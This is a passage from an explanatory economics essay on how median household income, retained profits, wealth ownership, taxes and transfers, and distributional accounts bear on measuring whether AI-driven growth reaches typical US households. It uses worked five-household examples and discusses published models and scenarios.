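Some of these distinctions are arbitrary. Interest on bonds in a retirement account counts as money income every year, but dividends on shares in the account don't. If a 45-year-old's 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, gains $20,000 because share prices rise, her money income doesn't change. When she retires and withdraws $1,000 a month, all $12,000 a year counts, even the part that returns her own savings, which the survey already counted as wages. If she withdraws the whole balance at once, none of it counts.

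People also underreport the kinds of capital income that surveys do count. In an older Census Bureau estimate, the bureau's surveys captured about 99 percent of the wages and salaries in comparable national accounts data, but 89 percent of all money income. If wages made up three quarters of the total, the surveys captured only about 60 percent of the rest, which includes benefits and pensions as well as interest and dividends.

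### When a firm keeps its profits

Suppose a firm in the five-household economy earns the extra 100 and spends it on new machines instead of paying it out. GDP per household rises from 100 to 120, because GDP includes profits whether or not the owners receive them. No household receives any of the extra 100 as cash, so the surveyed incomes are still 20, 40, 60, 80 and 300, with a median of 60.

If household E owns the firm, the surveyed median of 60 is correct. E's income is really 400, and C is no better off. But if all five households own equal parts of the firm, each gains 20. Their true incomes are then 40, 60, 80, 100 and 320. The true median is 80, and the survey misses a quarter of it.

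If the firm had paid the 100 to its five equal owners as dividends, the surveyed median would have been 80. So the official median can change when companies pay out more or less of their profits, even if their owners are equally well off either way. The large cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers for AI, partly out of profits they could have paid to shareholders.

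Adding retained profits to income allows a better comparison with GDP than adding capital gains, which GDP excludes. Some of the definitions in the Census Bureau's *Alternative Measures of Income Definitions* include capital gains. Counting both would count the same money twice, because a company's share price tends to rise when it retains profits.

Capital gains can also be far larger than profits. According to FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026), the richest 1 percent's holdings rose in value from $23.3 trillion in the first quarter of 2025 to $28.3 trillion in the third. The increase equals about a sixth of annual US GDP, and most of it came from rising share prices, as investors paid more for the profits they expected. If those profits never arrive, a median that included capital gains would have counted income that the economy never produced.

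### Who owns shares and wealth

How much capital income the official median misses depends on what the middle household owns. The Federal Reserve estimates this every quarter in its Distributional Financial Accounts. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports the figures for the second quarter of 2026. The last column divides each group's share of wealth by its share of households.

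| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of wealth | Average wealth, compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 32.5% | 32.5 times |
| Next 9 percent | 36.4% | 4 times |
| Next 40 percent | 28.8% | 0.72 times |
| Bottom 50 percent | 2.3% | 0.05 times |

The top 1 percent's share of wealth is the highest since the series began in 1989. Wealth has also become more concentrated within that group. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown 68 percent.

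Shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The top 1 percent own about 51 percent of shares and mutual funds, and the bottom half own 1.1 percent, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The average household in the bottom half therefore owns about 2 percent of what it would own if shares were divided equally. In the five-household economy, equal ownership gave C an extra 20. Two percent of that is about 0.4, which would make the true median 60.4. Even if C owned ten times as much, the true median would be only 64. The surveyed median is therefore much closer to the true median under actual U.S. ownership than it would be under equal ownership.

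The middle household probably owns more stock through its pension than directly. The Fed counts 401(k)-type accounts separately from shares and funds, and ownership of these accounts is less concentrated. Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth own roughly 27 percent of shares and funds, but only 10.6 percent of the money in 401(k)-type accounts, according to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026). Beren notes that the bottom half's wealth is mostly in mortgaged homes, whose value depends little on AI companies' profits.

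Suppose a household with the median income of $87,460 has $50,000 of shares in a 401(k), and the companies retain profits worth 3 percent of their share price each year. Money income leaves out the household's $1,500 share of these profits, which equals 1.7 percent of its money income. If the omitted amount stayed at 1.7 percent of money income, leaving it out would not affect measured growth. But if AI doubled those profits in a single year, the household's true income would grow about 1.7 percentage points faster than its money income, a large difference when the official median rose 2.6 percent in 2025.

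These ownership figures have two weaknesses. The Fed ranks households by wealth, so its middle household isn't the one with the median income. A retired couple who own their home outright can have a low income and a lot of wealth. The figures also depend on a survey of household finances done only every three years. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that Fed staff fill in the quarters between surveys and forecast each group's assets and debts after the most recent one. If middle-income households have bought a lot of shares during the AI boom, the latest figures could miss it.

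### How automation can raise the return on wealth

Concentrated ownership has a larger effect on incomes if AI also raises the return on what people own. In standard long-run theory, any such rise is temporary. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, dropped an assumption behind that result. In their model, families sometimes lose their fortunes, for example because a business fails or an heir spends everything. New savers then have to build up wealth from nothing, and they supply more capital only if it pays more. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run return on wealth is:

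return = ρ + p × σ × capital share

Here ρ measures how impatient people are, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, σ measures how reluctant people are to postpone spending, and the capital share excludes depreciation. If p is zero, the return is always ρ, as in the standard theory, but if p is above zero, automation raises the capital share and permanently raises the return.

A higher return leaves less for wages. In a competitive economy, workers and owners divide the gains from higher productivity like this:

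productivity growth = labor share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of using capital

The cost of using a machine for a year is the return its owner requires plus its depreciation. Suppose labor receives 65.5 percent of income, productivity rises 2.5 percent and the cost of using capital rises 10 percent. Capital owners receive the other 34.5 percent of income, so the 10 percent rise takes up 3.45 points. This is more than the entire productivity gain, so the average wage has to fall by about 1.5 percent. If productivity rose 10 percent instead, the average wage would also rise 10 percent. In this model, AI's effect on average wages therefore depends on how large its productivity gains are compared with the rise in the return to capital.

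Moll and colleagues calibrated a fuller version of the model by assuming that automation of routine jobs caused the whole rise in the US capital share between 1980 and 2014, from 34.5 to 42.8 percent. In the long run, average wages barely changed and the median wage fell. These were the effects on total income, including capital income:

| Position in the income distribution | Change in income |
|---|---|
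| Below the 50th percentile | Down 5 to 10% |
| 50th to 80th percentile | Little change |
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | Up about 20% |
| Top 0.1 percent | Up about 55% |

Under the standard assumption about capital, the same automation raised incomes by 10 to 18 percent across the whole distribution. Automation should therefore help the median household if returns to capital don't stay high, but if they do, GDP per capita should rise while median income falls.

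There is some evidence for higher returns. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on wealthy Americans' portfolios has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest rates on safe assets fell. Incomes between 1980 and 2012 roughly followed the pattern in the table, but high earners' wages grew more than in the model, and incomes at the top rose faster than the model can explain. The calibration probably overstates the effect of automation, because other things also reduced the labor share. However, it includes a productivity gain of only about 2 percent, and the gain from AI could be much larger.

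Tax records also miss some capital income because they leave out the profits that companies retain. In those records, capital income accounts for as little as 30 percent of income growth at the very top. It accounts for about 70 percent in data that assign retained profits to shareholders, although researchers disagree about how to assign them.

### The case that a falling labor share raises wages

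The economists David Autor and B.N. Kausik are more optimistic. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, they argue that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than lower them. Their starting point is that:

average wage = labor share × output per hour

The average wage can rise while the labor share falls, as long as output per hour grows enough. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour worked. If the actual labor share is above that level, more automation raises the average wage.

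Using US data from 1954 to 2019 and data from eleven other rich countries starting in 1995, they estimate that the labor share is too high in all twelve. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) goes with a 2.4 percent rise in the average wage. On this estimate, the falling labor share produced about 16 percent of US wage growth over the period. In the other countries, the labor share rose slightly, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

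The argument that wages can rise while the labor share falls is sound, but the estimates have a serious problem. In the simplest version of their equation, in which λ is the labor share and k is capital per hour, output per hour is proportional to k^(1 − λ). A 1 percent rise in the labor share then changes the wage by this percentage:

1 − λ × ln k

If λ is 0.6 and k is $200 per hour, the result is about −2.2, so a lower labor share raises wages. But if the same capital is expressed in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2 and the result is about +2.0, so a lower labor share reduces wages. This happens because a number above 1 gets larger when raised to a higher power and a number below 1 gets smaller, so the choice of unit decides whether automation appears to raise output. Autor and Kausik's full equation includes the same logarithm. Fitting it to data doesn't solve the problem, because they assume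 this part of the equation instead of estimating it. Their figures of 2.4 and 16 percent are therefore weak evidence about what AI will do to wages.

The size of the estimate is also hard to reconcile with Moll and colleagues' results. In their calibration, the labor share falls by about 13 percent, from 65.5 to 57.2 percent of income. Multiplying that fall by 2.4 would mean average wages rise by about 30 percent, but they found almost no change.

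Autor and Kausik point out other limits of their result. It concerns the average wage, which can rise while some workers' pay falls. It also assumes competitive markets. If the labor share fell because companies gained the power to charge higher prices or pay less, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) raise the related objection that some jobs pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere, which gives firms a particular incentive to automate those jobs. The workers who lose them move to lower-paid work, so their losses are larger than in a competitive market.

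### When to use the labor share with the median

The labor share does cover retained profits, because they are part of the total income it is measured against. It can therefore help in interpreting an unchanged median. Suppose wages make up 300 of the original 500 in the five-household economy, a labor share of 60 percent. The table shows four possible distributions of the extra 100.

| Where the extra 100 goes | Labor share | Surveyed median | True median |
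|---|---|---|---|
| Retained profit, E owns the firm | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Retained profit, equal ownership | 50% | 60 | 80 |
| A raise of 100 for E | 67% | 60 | 60 |
| A raise of 20 for every household | 67% | 80 | 80 |

If the surveyed median is flat and the labor share falls, the gains have probably gone to owners of capital. The labor share can't show who those owners are, since it is the same in the first two rows, as is the surveyed median. In the United States, the outcome would probably be much closer to the first row, based on the Fed's ownership figures.

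The labor share is misleading when the gains go to a few very well-paid workers. In the third row it rises, but only E has gained. This could happen with AI if companies pay a small number of researchers and executives enormous salaries. Business owners' income is also hard to classify, because a doctor who owns a practice earns money from both her work and her investment in it. In tax data, Moll and colleagues find that capital income explains about 60 percent of income growth for the top 0.1 percent if all the profits of certain closely held companies count as capital income, but about 30 percent if most of those profits count as pay.

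A fall in the labor share also doesn't always mean that investors in new technology are gaining. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites research that found much of the measured rise in the capital share came from housing and from higher markups over costs. The capital share includes the rent homeowners save by living in their own homes, and many of those homeowners have incomes near the median.

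Higher depreciation can also lower the labor share. Suppose output is 100, with 60 going to wages, 15 to replacing worn-out equipment and 25 to profit. If firms switch to servers that wear out faster, output might rise to 105 and depreciation to 20, while wages and profit stay the same. The labor share of output falls from 60 to 57 percent, although owners have gained nothing. The labor share of output net of depreciation stays at 71 percent, so it is the better measure while AI companies are buying so much short-lived hardware.

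A low labor share is least worrying where most people own some of the capital. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, automation reduces household consumption in a scenario with concentrated ownership and raises it in one with broader ownership. The scenarios also differ in productivity and other respects, so ownership may explain only part of the difference. Autor and Kausik give the example of Norway, which invests its oil profits in a national fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norwegians can gain from the fund through public services and lower taxes rather than dividends, and their money income wouldn't include those gains.

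## Taxes, transfers and the median household

Norway's fund can share income from capital without paying cash to anyone. Most governments redistribute more directly, by taxing some households and paying others. Suppose the government in the five-household economy takes all of the 100 that household E gains and gives 20 to each household. Incomes go from 20, 40, 60, 80 and 300 to 40, 60, 80, 100 and 320, and the median rises from 60 to 80. Before taxes and transfers, the median is still 60. (A 100 percent tax would leave E no reason to earn the extra money, but it keeps the example simple.)

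### Income before and after taxes and transfers

US statistics use four main definitions of income:

- Market income is what households receive from private sources, such as wages, business profits, interest, dividends, rent and private pensions.
- Money income, which the official median uses, adds cash benefits such as Social Security.
- Post-tax income subtracts income and payroll taxes from money income and adds tax credits. It is the Census Bureau's nearest equivalent to disposable income.
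- Income after all taxes and transfers also includes benefits in kind, such as food aid, housing subsidies and public health insurance.

*Household Income Set Record High in 2025* (Bannister, 2026) reports the post-tax medians from the Census Bureau's latest release. The table compares them with median money income, all in 2025 dollars.

| Median household income | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
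| Money income | $85,210 | $87,460 | 2.6% |
| Post-tax income | $73,760 | $76,060 | 3.1% |

The two medians rose by almost the same amount, $2,250 and $2,300. If taxes had taken the same share of income in both years, the post-tax median would have risen only about $1,950. A 2025 tax law probably explains some of the difference. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Harmful 2025 Republican Reconciliation Law* (2026) says the law raised the maximum child tax credit from $2,000 to $2,200 for families with middle and higher incomes. The law also cuts food assistance and health coverage, mostly after 2025, but neither median will show those cuts directly because neither counts in-kind benefits.

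Post-tax income is partly an estimate. The survey doesn't ask people what they paid in tax, so the Census Bureau applies federal and state tax rules to each household's reported income, as its *Post-tax Income Inequality Rose From 2009 to 2024* explains. If a household forgets to report a pension, its estimated tax will be wrong as well as its income.

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) uses the broadest definitions, counting realized capital gains, employers' health insurance contributions and public health insurance. Its "income before transfers and taxes" differs from market income because it includes Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. A retired couple living entirely on $40,000 of Social Security has no market income, but under this definition their income is $40,000 plus the value of Medicare.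 The final measure adds benefits from federal, state and local programs but subtracts only federal taxes, so it somewhat overstates what households have left.

The Office publishes averages for each fifth of households instead of a median, and its latest figures are for 2022. If the delay stays the same, its figures for 2026 would come out around 2030.

Broader definitions of income tend to show more growth in the middle. Using the Office's data, Watson and Kraschel of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, report that the average income of the middle three fifths of households has risen 65 percent since 1979. Nolan, Roser and Thewissen found that the US median rose only 11 percent between 1979 and 2013. The two figures cover different periods and use different measures. The Office counts health insurance as income and uses the PCE price index, which rises more slowly than the CPI.

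*The Devil's in the Definitions* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares definitions of income using the same survey. It finds that market income grew less between 2004 and 2024 than money income, post-tax income or disposable income. The poverty rate based on market income fell 0.6 percentage points, while the rates based on the other three fell about 1.5 to 1.7 points. Taxes and transfers therefore accounted for part of the improvement in American incomes over those two decades.

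### How the form of a payment changes the median

Whether redistribution raises the official median depends on how the government pays it out. The table shows four ways to give each of the five households 20.

| What each household receives | Median market income | Median money income | Median post-tax income | Median after all taxes and transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cash benefit of 20 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
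| A tax credit of 20 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Health insurance that costs 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Shares that pay 20 in dividends | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Official median household income excludes tax credits and health insurance benefits. During the pandemic, it therefore left out the stimulus payments, which Congress issued as tax credits. A couple with two children could receive up to $11,400 in three payments. According to the Census Bureau, the ratio of income at the 90th percentile to income at the 10th fell between 2019 and 2020 when measured after taxes, but rose slightly when measured before taxes.

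With the cash benefit, money income has the opposite problem. It counts both E's 400 before tax and the benefits that E's tax paid for, so the five incomes add up to 700 in an economy that produces 600. Mean money income is 140, while GDP per household is 120. The median is right, but comparing it with the mean would exaggerate inequality.

In the last row, the government gives away shares instead of money, and the dividends count as market income. A rise in the market median can therefore also come from redistribution of ownership.

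### Two readings of the same household

When a transfer raises household C's income from 60 to 80, C can buy a third more than before but still earns 60. The figure to use is 80 for judging C's living standard and 60 for judging whether growth raised C's earnings.

The main argument for tracking income after taxes and transfers is that people live on it. If a government spends a tenth of the country's income on the middle class, its statistics should reflect the result, and market income would not. Market income also exaggerates the loss of income at retirement. When a couple stops work and starts to draw the Social Security pensions they paid into for 40 years, their market income might fall to almost zero, so anyone who tracks it should limit it to working-age households.

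The argument for tracking market income is that transfers can hide a failing labor market. The Jabberwocking blog post *Median income is the best measure of an economy* calls it "a distant second best" to make up for slow growth in market income with transfers. The official median can't separate market income from transfers because, as the Minneapolis Fed points out, it changes with income support programs and financial markets as well as the labor market.

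Transfers also depend on politics. The Economic Policy Institute, using Congressional Budget Office data, puts the average income of the middle fifth of non-elderly households after taxes and transfers at $104,951 in 2021 and $96,939 in 2022, in 2025 dollars. This 8 percent fall came as temporary pandemic programs expired. If the group's income had grown as fast as the average since 1979, it would have been $116,259 in 2022. This is consistent with the 65 percent growth reported by Watson and Kraschel, since a group's income can grow substantially but more slowly than the average.

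For these reasons, some researchers want governments to focus on "predistribution", or policies that change people's incomes before taxes and transfers. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) argues that predistribution should take priority, with redistribution as a complement. The Economic Policy Institute's *Policymakers have tried tax cuts to compensate losses in market income growth* argues that 45 years of relying on tax cuts have failed to narrow the gap.

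There is also some evidence that people care where their income comes from. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67 percent said a future where robots did most jobs would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. They also cite an experiment in a refugee camp, where paid work improved people's well-being more than cash alone. A survey about an imagined future is weak evidence of how people would feel in it, and refugees with nothing to do are an unusual group. But if the finding holds more widely, C would lose something by giving up a job that pays 60 for a transfer of 60, and no measure of total income would show that loss.

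### What public health insurance is worth

The two medians are harder to compare because some transfers are not cash. In the Congressional Budget Office's figures, the fastest-growing benefits for poor households are Medicaid, which is public health insurance for people with low incomes, and its counterpart for children. For the poorest fifth of households, the cost of these benefits rose from 9 percent of income before transfers and taxes in 1979 to 48 percent in 2022. The Peterson Foundation gives that group's average income in 2022 as $26,200, so the insurance was worth about $12,600 per household if valued at cost.

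Statisticians usually count health insurance as income at its average cost per person enrolled. This is better than counting each person's medical bills, which would make a heart attack look like a rise in income. But average cost still tends to overstate what the insurance is worth to a household, because a family can't use $12,600 of insurance to pay the rent. Equitable Growth's *Slow wage growth is the key to understanding U.S. inequality* cites research showing that people value in-kind benefits at less than their cost.

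Some older Census Bureau estimates used a different method, called fungible value, which counted Medicaid only to the extent that it freed up money the household would otherwise have spent on medical care. A family that could barely afford food and housing had no such money, so its coverage was valued at zero. This valuation is hard to accept, because these families would have the most trouble getting care without insurance.

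Rising medical prices can also make a household look richer than it is. Suppose a household's insurance costs the government $10,000, and next year the same coverage costs $10,500 while prices in general rise 2 percent. After adjusting for general inflation, the household appears to be almost $300 richer, although it gets the same care.

The method of valuing health benefits probably matters less for median income than for incomes at the bottom. Most Medicaid goes to households that would be below the median however it is valued, so it rarely changes which household is in the middle. Medicare matters more because many retired households are near the middle. As a result, median income after all taxes and transfers can rise because hospitals charge more.

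### Who gained between 2000 and 2023

The value of health insurance also affects who appears to have gained from recent US growth. Equitable Growth used Bureau of Economic Analysis data that divide personal income among tenths of households. After inflation, total personal income grew 66 percent between 2000 and 2023, partly because there were more households. It grew 80 percent for the poorest tenth and 59 percent for the eighth tenth from the bottom, the slowest growth of any tenth. Income grew faster than average for the bottom half and the top tenth, and slower for every tenth in between.

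The table shows the percentage-point change in each group's share of personal income. The figures to 2024 come from Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024*.

| Households | Share, 2000–2023 | Share, 2000–2024 | Annual wage growth, 2000–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | +0.7 | +0.3 | 1.59% |
| 50th to 90th percentile | −1.5 | −2.4 | 1.67% |
| Top tenth | +0.8 | +2.1 | 1.92% |

Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles lagged because they depended more on wages, which grew only 1.74 percent a year overall, while every other kind of income grew at least 2 percent. Wages grew at similar rates in all three groups, but transfers rose from 31 to almost 39 percent of the bottom half's income, and the top tenth gained from business profits, interest and dividends.

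The bottom half's lead in income growth is fragile, partly because Medicare and Medicaid made up 48 percent of the growth in transfers and the data include them at cost. Suppose a household's income rose from 100 to 170, or 70 percent, compared with an average of 66 percent. Those totals include health insurance, which rose from 10 to 27. If the insurance is worth only half its cost to the household, its income rose from 95 to 156.5, or 65 percent. Applying the same discount to everyone would also lower the average somewhat, but the bottom half's lead would still shrink. By 2024, that lead was small even with insurance counted at full cost. In 2025, real income grew an estimated 1.5 percent for the poorest fifth and 2.1 percent overall, according to Equitable Growth (2026).

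Equitable Growth blames weak wage growth on workers' lack of bargaining power, but the data can't show that. Some of the shift from wages to transfers must have come from baby boomers retiring. The data also leave out capital gains, and including them would raise the top tenth's share.

Neither of the usual summary measures shows this pattern clearly. The Gini coefficient was 0.458 in 2023, almost the same as its average of 0.457 since 2000. The median household is at the boundary between the half that beat the average and the group that lagged, so its income is a poor guide to how households at the 75th percentile are doing. If AI mostly affects well-paid office work, those households could lose ground without changing the median.

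### Four scenarios for AI and the federal budget

Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI might affect incomes and the US federal budget over 30 years. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projections, which already assume that over the next decade AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Their scenarios add further productivity growth on top of that.

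| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer people working | Who gets the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth | 16% |
| 3. Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Top fifth | 16% |
| 4. Owners of capital win | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 35% |

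The extra GDP is measured against the no-AI path, the course the economy would have taken without AI's additional effect. In scenario 2, the median household gains nothing from AI, but its income could still grow because the projections have productivity rising 1.1 percent a year even without that effect. Median income would then rise over the 30 years while falling further behind GDP per capita.

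These scenarios are assumptions about who gains, and Dynan and colleagues don't say how likely they are. Scenario 2 is extreme because it gives nothing to four fifths of the population. Dynan and colleagues also leave out cases where AI helps lower-paid workers most, although they cite research suggesting that it might.

The tax system collects more in scenario 2 than in scenario 1, because the richest fifth pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. No law sends the extra money to middle-income households, so it improves the federal budget instead. After 30 years, federal debt is 49 percentage points of GDP lower than in the Congressional Budget Office's projection, which has it rising from 101 to 175 percent of GDP. Unless Congress acts, median income after taxes therefore stays almost as flat as median income before taxes.

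In the five-household example, growth of 16 percent adds 80 to total income, all of it to E. A tax of 25.9 percent on that gain raises about 21, or about 4 per household if shared equally, so C's income rises from 60 to 64, or 7 percent. For C to keep up with GDP, Congress would have to tax 60 percent of the gain and share it equally. In general, if all growth goes to the top and the government pays everyone the same amount, the share of the gain it must take for the median household to keep up equals the median income divided by the mean. US mean household income is about 40 percent above the median, so the share would be about 70 percent.

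In scenario 4, the gap is larger and the tax rate on the gains is lower. Dynan and colleagues estimate a rate of only about 15 percent on AI's extra capital income, because investors pay little tax on the returns from new equipment and can defer tax on capital gains. Debt therefore falls by 49 percent of GDP, the same as in scenario 2, even though growth doubles. At the 25.9 percent rate, it would fall by 94 percent of GDP. In the five-household economy, E gains 175 and pays 26 in tax, which would raise C's income by only 9 percent in an economy that is 35 percent larger.

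The median is a poor guide to the job losses in scenario 3. About 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any one time, more than the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. Even if each of them lived in a separate household that dropped from above the median to below it, the median would fall only to about today's 48th percentile, roughly 4 percent lower. The losses are much larger for the people affected. Unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, so someone out of work for a full year gets at most about a quarter of their former annual pay. The losses can also last. A study cited by Dynan and colleagues found that telephone operators replaced by mechanical switches tended to have worse-paid jobs or no job at all a decade later.

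Dynan and colleagues list possible policy responses, some of which would not raise the official median income. Free preschool or cheaper public transportation would leave a household with more money to spend without changing its money income. A universal basic income paid in cash would count in full. If Congress paid the same amount as a tax credit, only the post-tax median would rise.

### Why retirees could fall behind

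Median income could lag GDP in Scenario 1, even though everyone's income from work and capital rises in proportion, because many households near the middle live partly on Social Security. A worker's first benefit depends on wages, so it rises when productivity growth raises pay, but after that the benefit rises only with prices.

Suppose one worker retires now and another with a similar career retires in 20 years, when AI has raised wages by 10 percent. The second worker's Social Security benefit is about 10 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The first worker's benefit buys the same amount as it did at retirement, however rich the country becomes. If a retired household gets half its income from Social Security and half from savings, and AI raises its income from savings by 16 percent after 30 years, its total income is only 8 percent higher.

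This lag also explains most of the budget's improvement. In scenario 1, debt falls by 39 percent of GDP, and 30 points of that come from benefits and public services growing more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues say part of the improvement may not happen, because policymakers have generally kept revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programs, roughly stable relative to GDP. If Congress raised benefits to keep up with the economy, retirees would gain and much of the improvement would disappear.

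Social Security also ties new benefits to the mean wage. In scenario 2, higher pay for the top fifth raises that mean, so middle earners who retire later could get slightly larger pensions even though their own pay never rose. Dynan and colleagues expect this effect to be very small within 30 years. In scenario 4, all the extra income goes to capital, so there is no wage growth to raise new benefits. People who spend years without work would also get smaller pensions.

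After the first decade, the projections tie Medicare spending per person to GDP per capita, not to wages or consumer prices, and add extra growth because health costs usually rise faster than the economy. Retirees' income after all taxes and transfers would therefore appear to keep up with growth better than their pensions do, but much of the gain would be health insurance valued at cost, and their premiums for doctors' services would rise too. Retirees who own shares could also benefit if AI raises stock prices, but the official median leaves out capital gains.

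## Growth measured for each income group

When pay and profits grow but existing pensions don't, no single growth rate describes everyone's income. Statisticians can publish a growth rate for each part of the income distribution instead of choosing between the mean and the median. This takes more data than calculating either average, and economists disagree about which groups receive some of the income.

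### Weighting growth by income or by person

In the five-household economy, E's income rises from 300 to 400 and nobody else's changes. There are at least three ways to summarize this:

| Summary | Growth |
|---|---|
| Growth of mean income | 20% |
| Average of the five households' growth rates | 6.7% |
| Growth of median income | 0% |

The 20 percent growth of the mean and the 6.7 percent simple average are both averages of the same five growth rates (0, 0, 0, 0 and 33.3 percent), with different weights. Growth of the mean weights each household by its starting share of total income. E's share is 60 percent, and 60 percent of 33.3 is 20. The simple average gives every household the same weight, one fifth.

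GDP growth works like growth of the mean. A 10 percent raise for A would add 0.4 percent to total income, while a 10 percent raise for E would add 6 percent. In the simple average of the households' growth rates, either raise adds 2 percentage points. But a household whose income rises from 1 to 3 would dominate that average, because its income has grown 200 percent. For small changes, the simple average is close to the growth of Atkinson's measure with an inequality aversion of 1.

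According to BEA's *Distribution of Personal Income*, the richest fifth of US households received 52.8 percent of personal income in 2024 and the poorest fifth received 5.3 percent. The richest fifth's income growth therefore counts about ten times as much as the poorest fifth's toward growth in total personal income. This weighting made little difference in 2025, because incomes grew at similar rates across the distribution. BEA's early estimates of growth, not adjusted for inflation, are 4.1, 5.8, 5.0, 5.4 and 4.6 percent from the poorest fifth to the richest. The average is 4.9 percent weighted by income and 5.0 percent weighted equally.

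### Growth incidence curves

A growth incidence curve plots income growth against position in the income distribution, from the poorest households on the left to the richest on the right. If the curve slopes upward, richer households' incomes grew faster. In the five-household economy, the curve is flat at zero and then jumps to 33 percent at the right-hand end.

BEA's *Distribution of U.S. Personal Income* draws these curves for tenths of US households, adjusting each tenth for its own inflation rate. Between 2000 and 2024, mean income grew about 1.7 percent a year. The curve slopes down from about 2.0 percent in the bottom few tenths to about 1.4 percent, then rises for the richest tenth. Most of the downward slope comes from the years after 2015, especially the pandemic and its aftermath, when government transfers rose. The curves for 2000 to 2007 and 2008 to 2015 are much flatter.

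BEA calculates annual growth by dividing the total percentage change by the number of years. Its 1.7 percent figure therefore means a total rise of about 41 percent over 24 years, or about 1.4 percent a year compounded. Comparing the curve with GDP growth, which economists usually compound, requires converting one of them first.

A growth incidence curve normally compares ranks, and different households can hold the same rank in different years. In the earlier example in which A gets a much better job, B and C each lose 10 percent of their income and D loses 25 percent. The curve looks quite different:

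| Rank | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 20 (A) | 36 (B) | +80% |
| Second | 40 (B) | 54 (C) | +35% |
| Third | 60 (C) | 60 (D) | 0% |
| Fourth | 80 (D) | 70 (A) | −12.5% |
| Richest | 300 (E) | 400 (E) | +33% |

The curve appears to show large gains at the bottom, although three of the five households are worse off. Economists can instead draw a curve that follows the same households over time, but they can't do this with BEA's data, which come from a new cross-section of households each year.

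### Top income shares

The top 1 percent's income share is the part of total income that goes to the 1 percent of people or households with the highest incomes. It can differ between cases that have the same mean and median. Suppose 100 households have a mean income of 100 and a median of 60, and the richest has 1,500. Total income then grows by 2,000. The table compares two ways of distributing the increase.

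| | Before | Richest household gains 2,000 | Top 40 households gain 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Median | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Top 1 percent's share | 15% | 29% | 13% |

The gap between mean and median income is the same whether a given gain from AI goes to a few owners or to a large group of professionals above the median, so it can't show which of these happened.

Top shares also don't show whether most households gained. In the last column, the top 1 percent's share falls although 60 of the 100 households gained nothing. A growth incidence curve would show that those 60 had no growth, but one drawn in tenths would average the richest 1 percent with the nine households below it, so the two measures work best together.

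### How distributional accounts work

Calculating top shares for the whole economy requires distributional accounts, which divide all of national or personal income among income groups. Statisticians build them in four steps:

1. Take the total for one type of income from the national accounts, such as all dividends.
2. Find data on who receives it, such as tax returns, and divide the total in the same proportions. A household that reports a millionth of all reported dividends gets a millionth of the national total, which includes dividends that nobody reported.
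3. Do the same for every other type of income and add up what each person or household receives.
4. Rank people or households by the result and calculate each group's share and growth.

The groups' incomes add up to the national total, so their growth rates are consistent with growth in that total. This removes the mismatch between GDP and survey incomes that complicates comparisons with the official median.

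The difficulty is income with no record of who received it, such as the profits a company retains. Adding such income to the accounts changes the top 1 percent's share like this:

new share = old share × Y ÷ (Y + S) + s × S ÷ (Y + S)

Here Y is the income already assigned, S is the new type of income, and s is the top 1 percent's share of S. Adding S raises the top 1 percent's share of total income only if s is larger than their share of Y. The assumption about s can therefore matter a great deal when S is large.

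### The Bureau of Economic Analysis series

BEA's distributional accounts start in 2000 and divide personal income among households ranked by income adjusted for household size. They combine household surveys with aggregated tax records and other government data. In June 2026, BEA published provisional figures for 2024 and experimental early estimates for 2025, about three months before the Census Bureau published median income for 2025.

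To make the early estimates, BEA uses machine learning to find relationships between past distributions and national totals, such as total wages, and applies them to the latest totals. These estimates divide households only into fifths. Even for 2024, BEA gives the shares of the top 1 and top 5 percent as ranges, because they depend heavily on tax statistics that aren't available yet. BEA's series is therefore slowest and least certain at the top, where gains from AI might concentrate.

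Equitable Growth puts real growth in 2025 at 2.7 percent for the middle three fifths of households combined and 2 percent for the top fifth. The middle group's growth is close to the 2.6 percent rise in the official median, so the middle kept up with the average that year on both measures.

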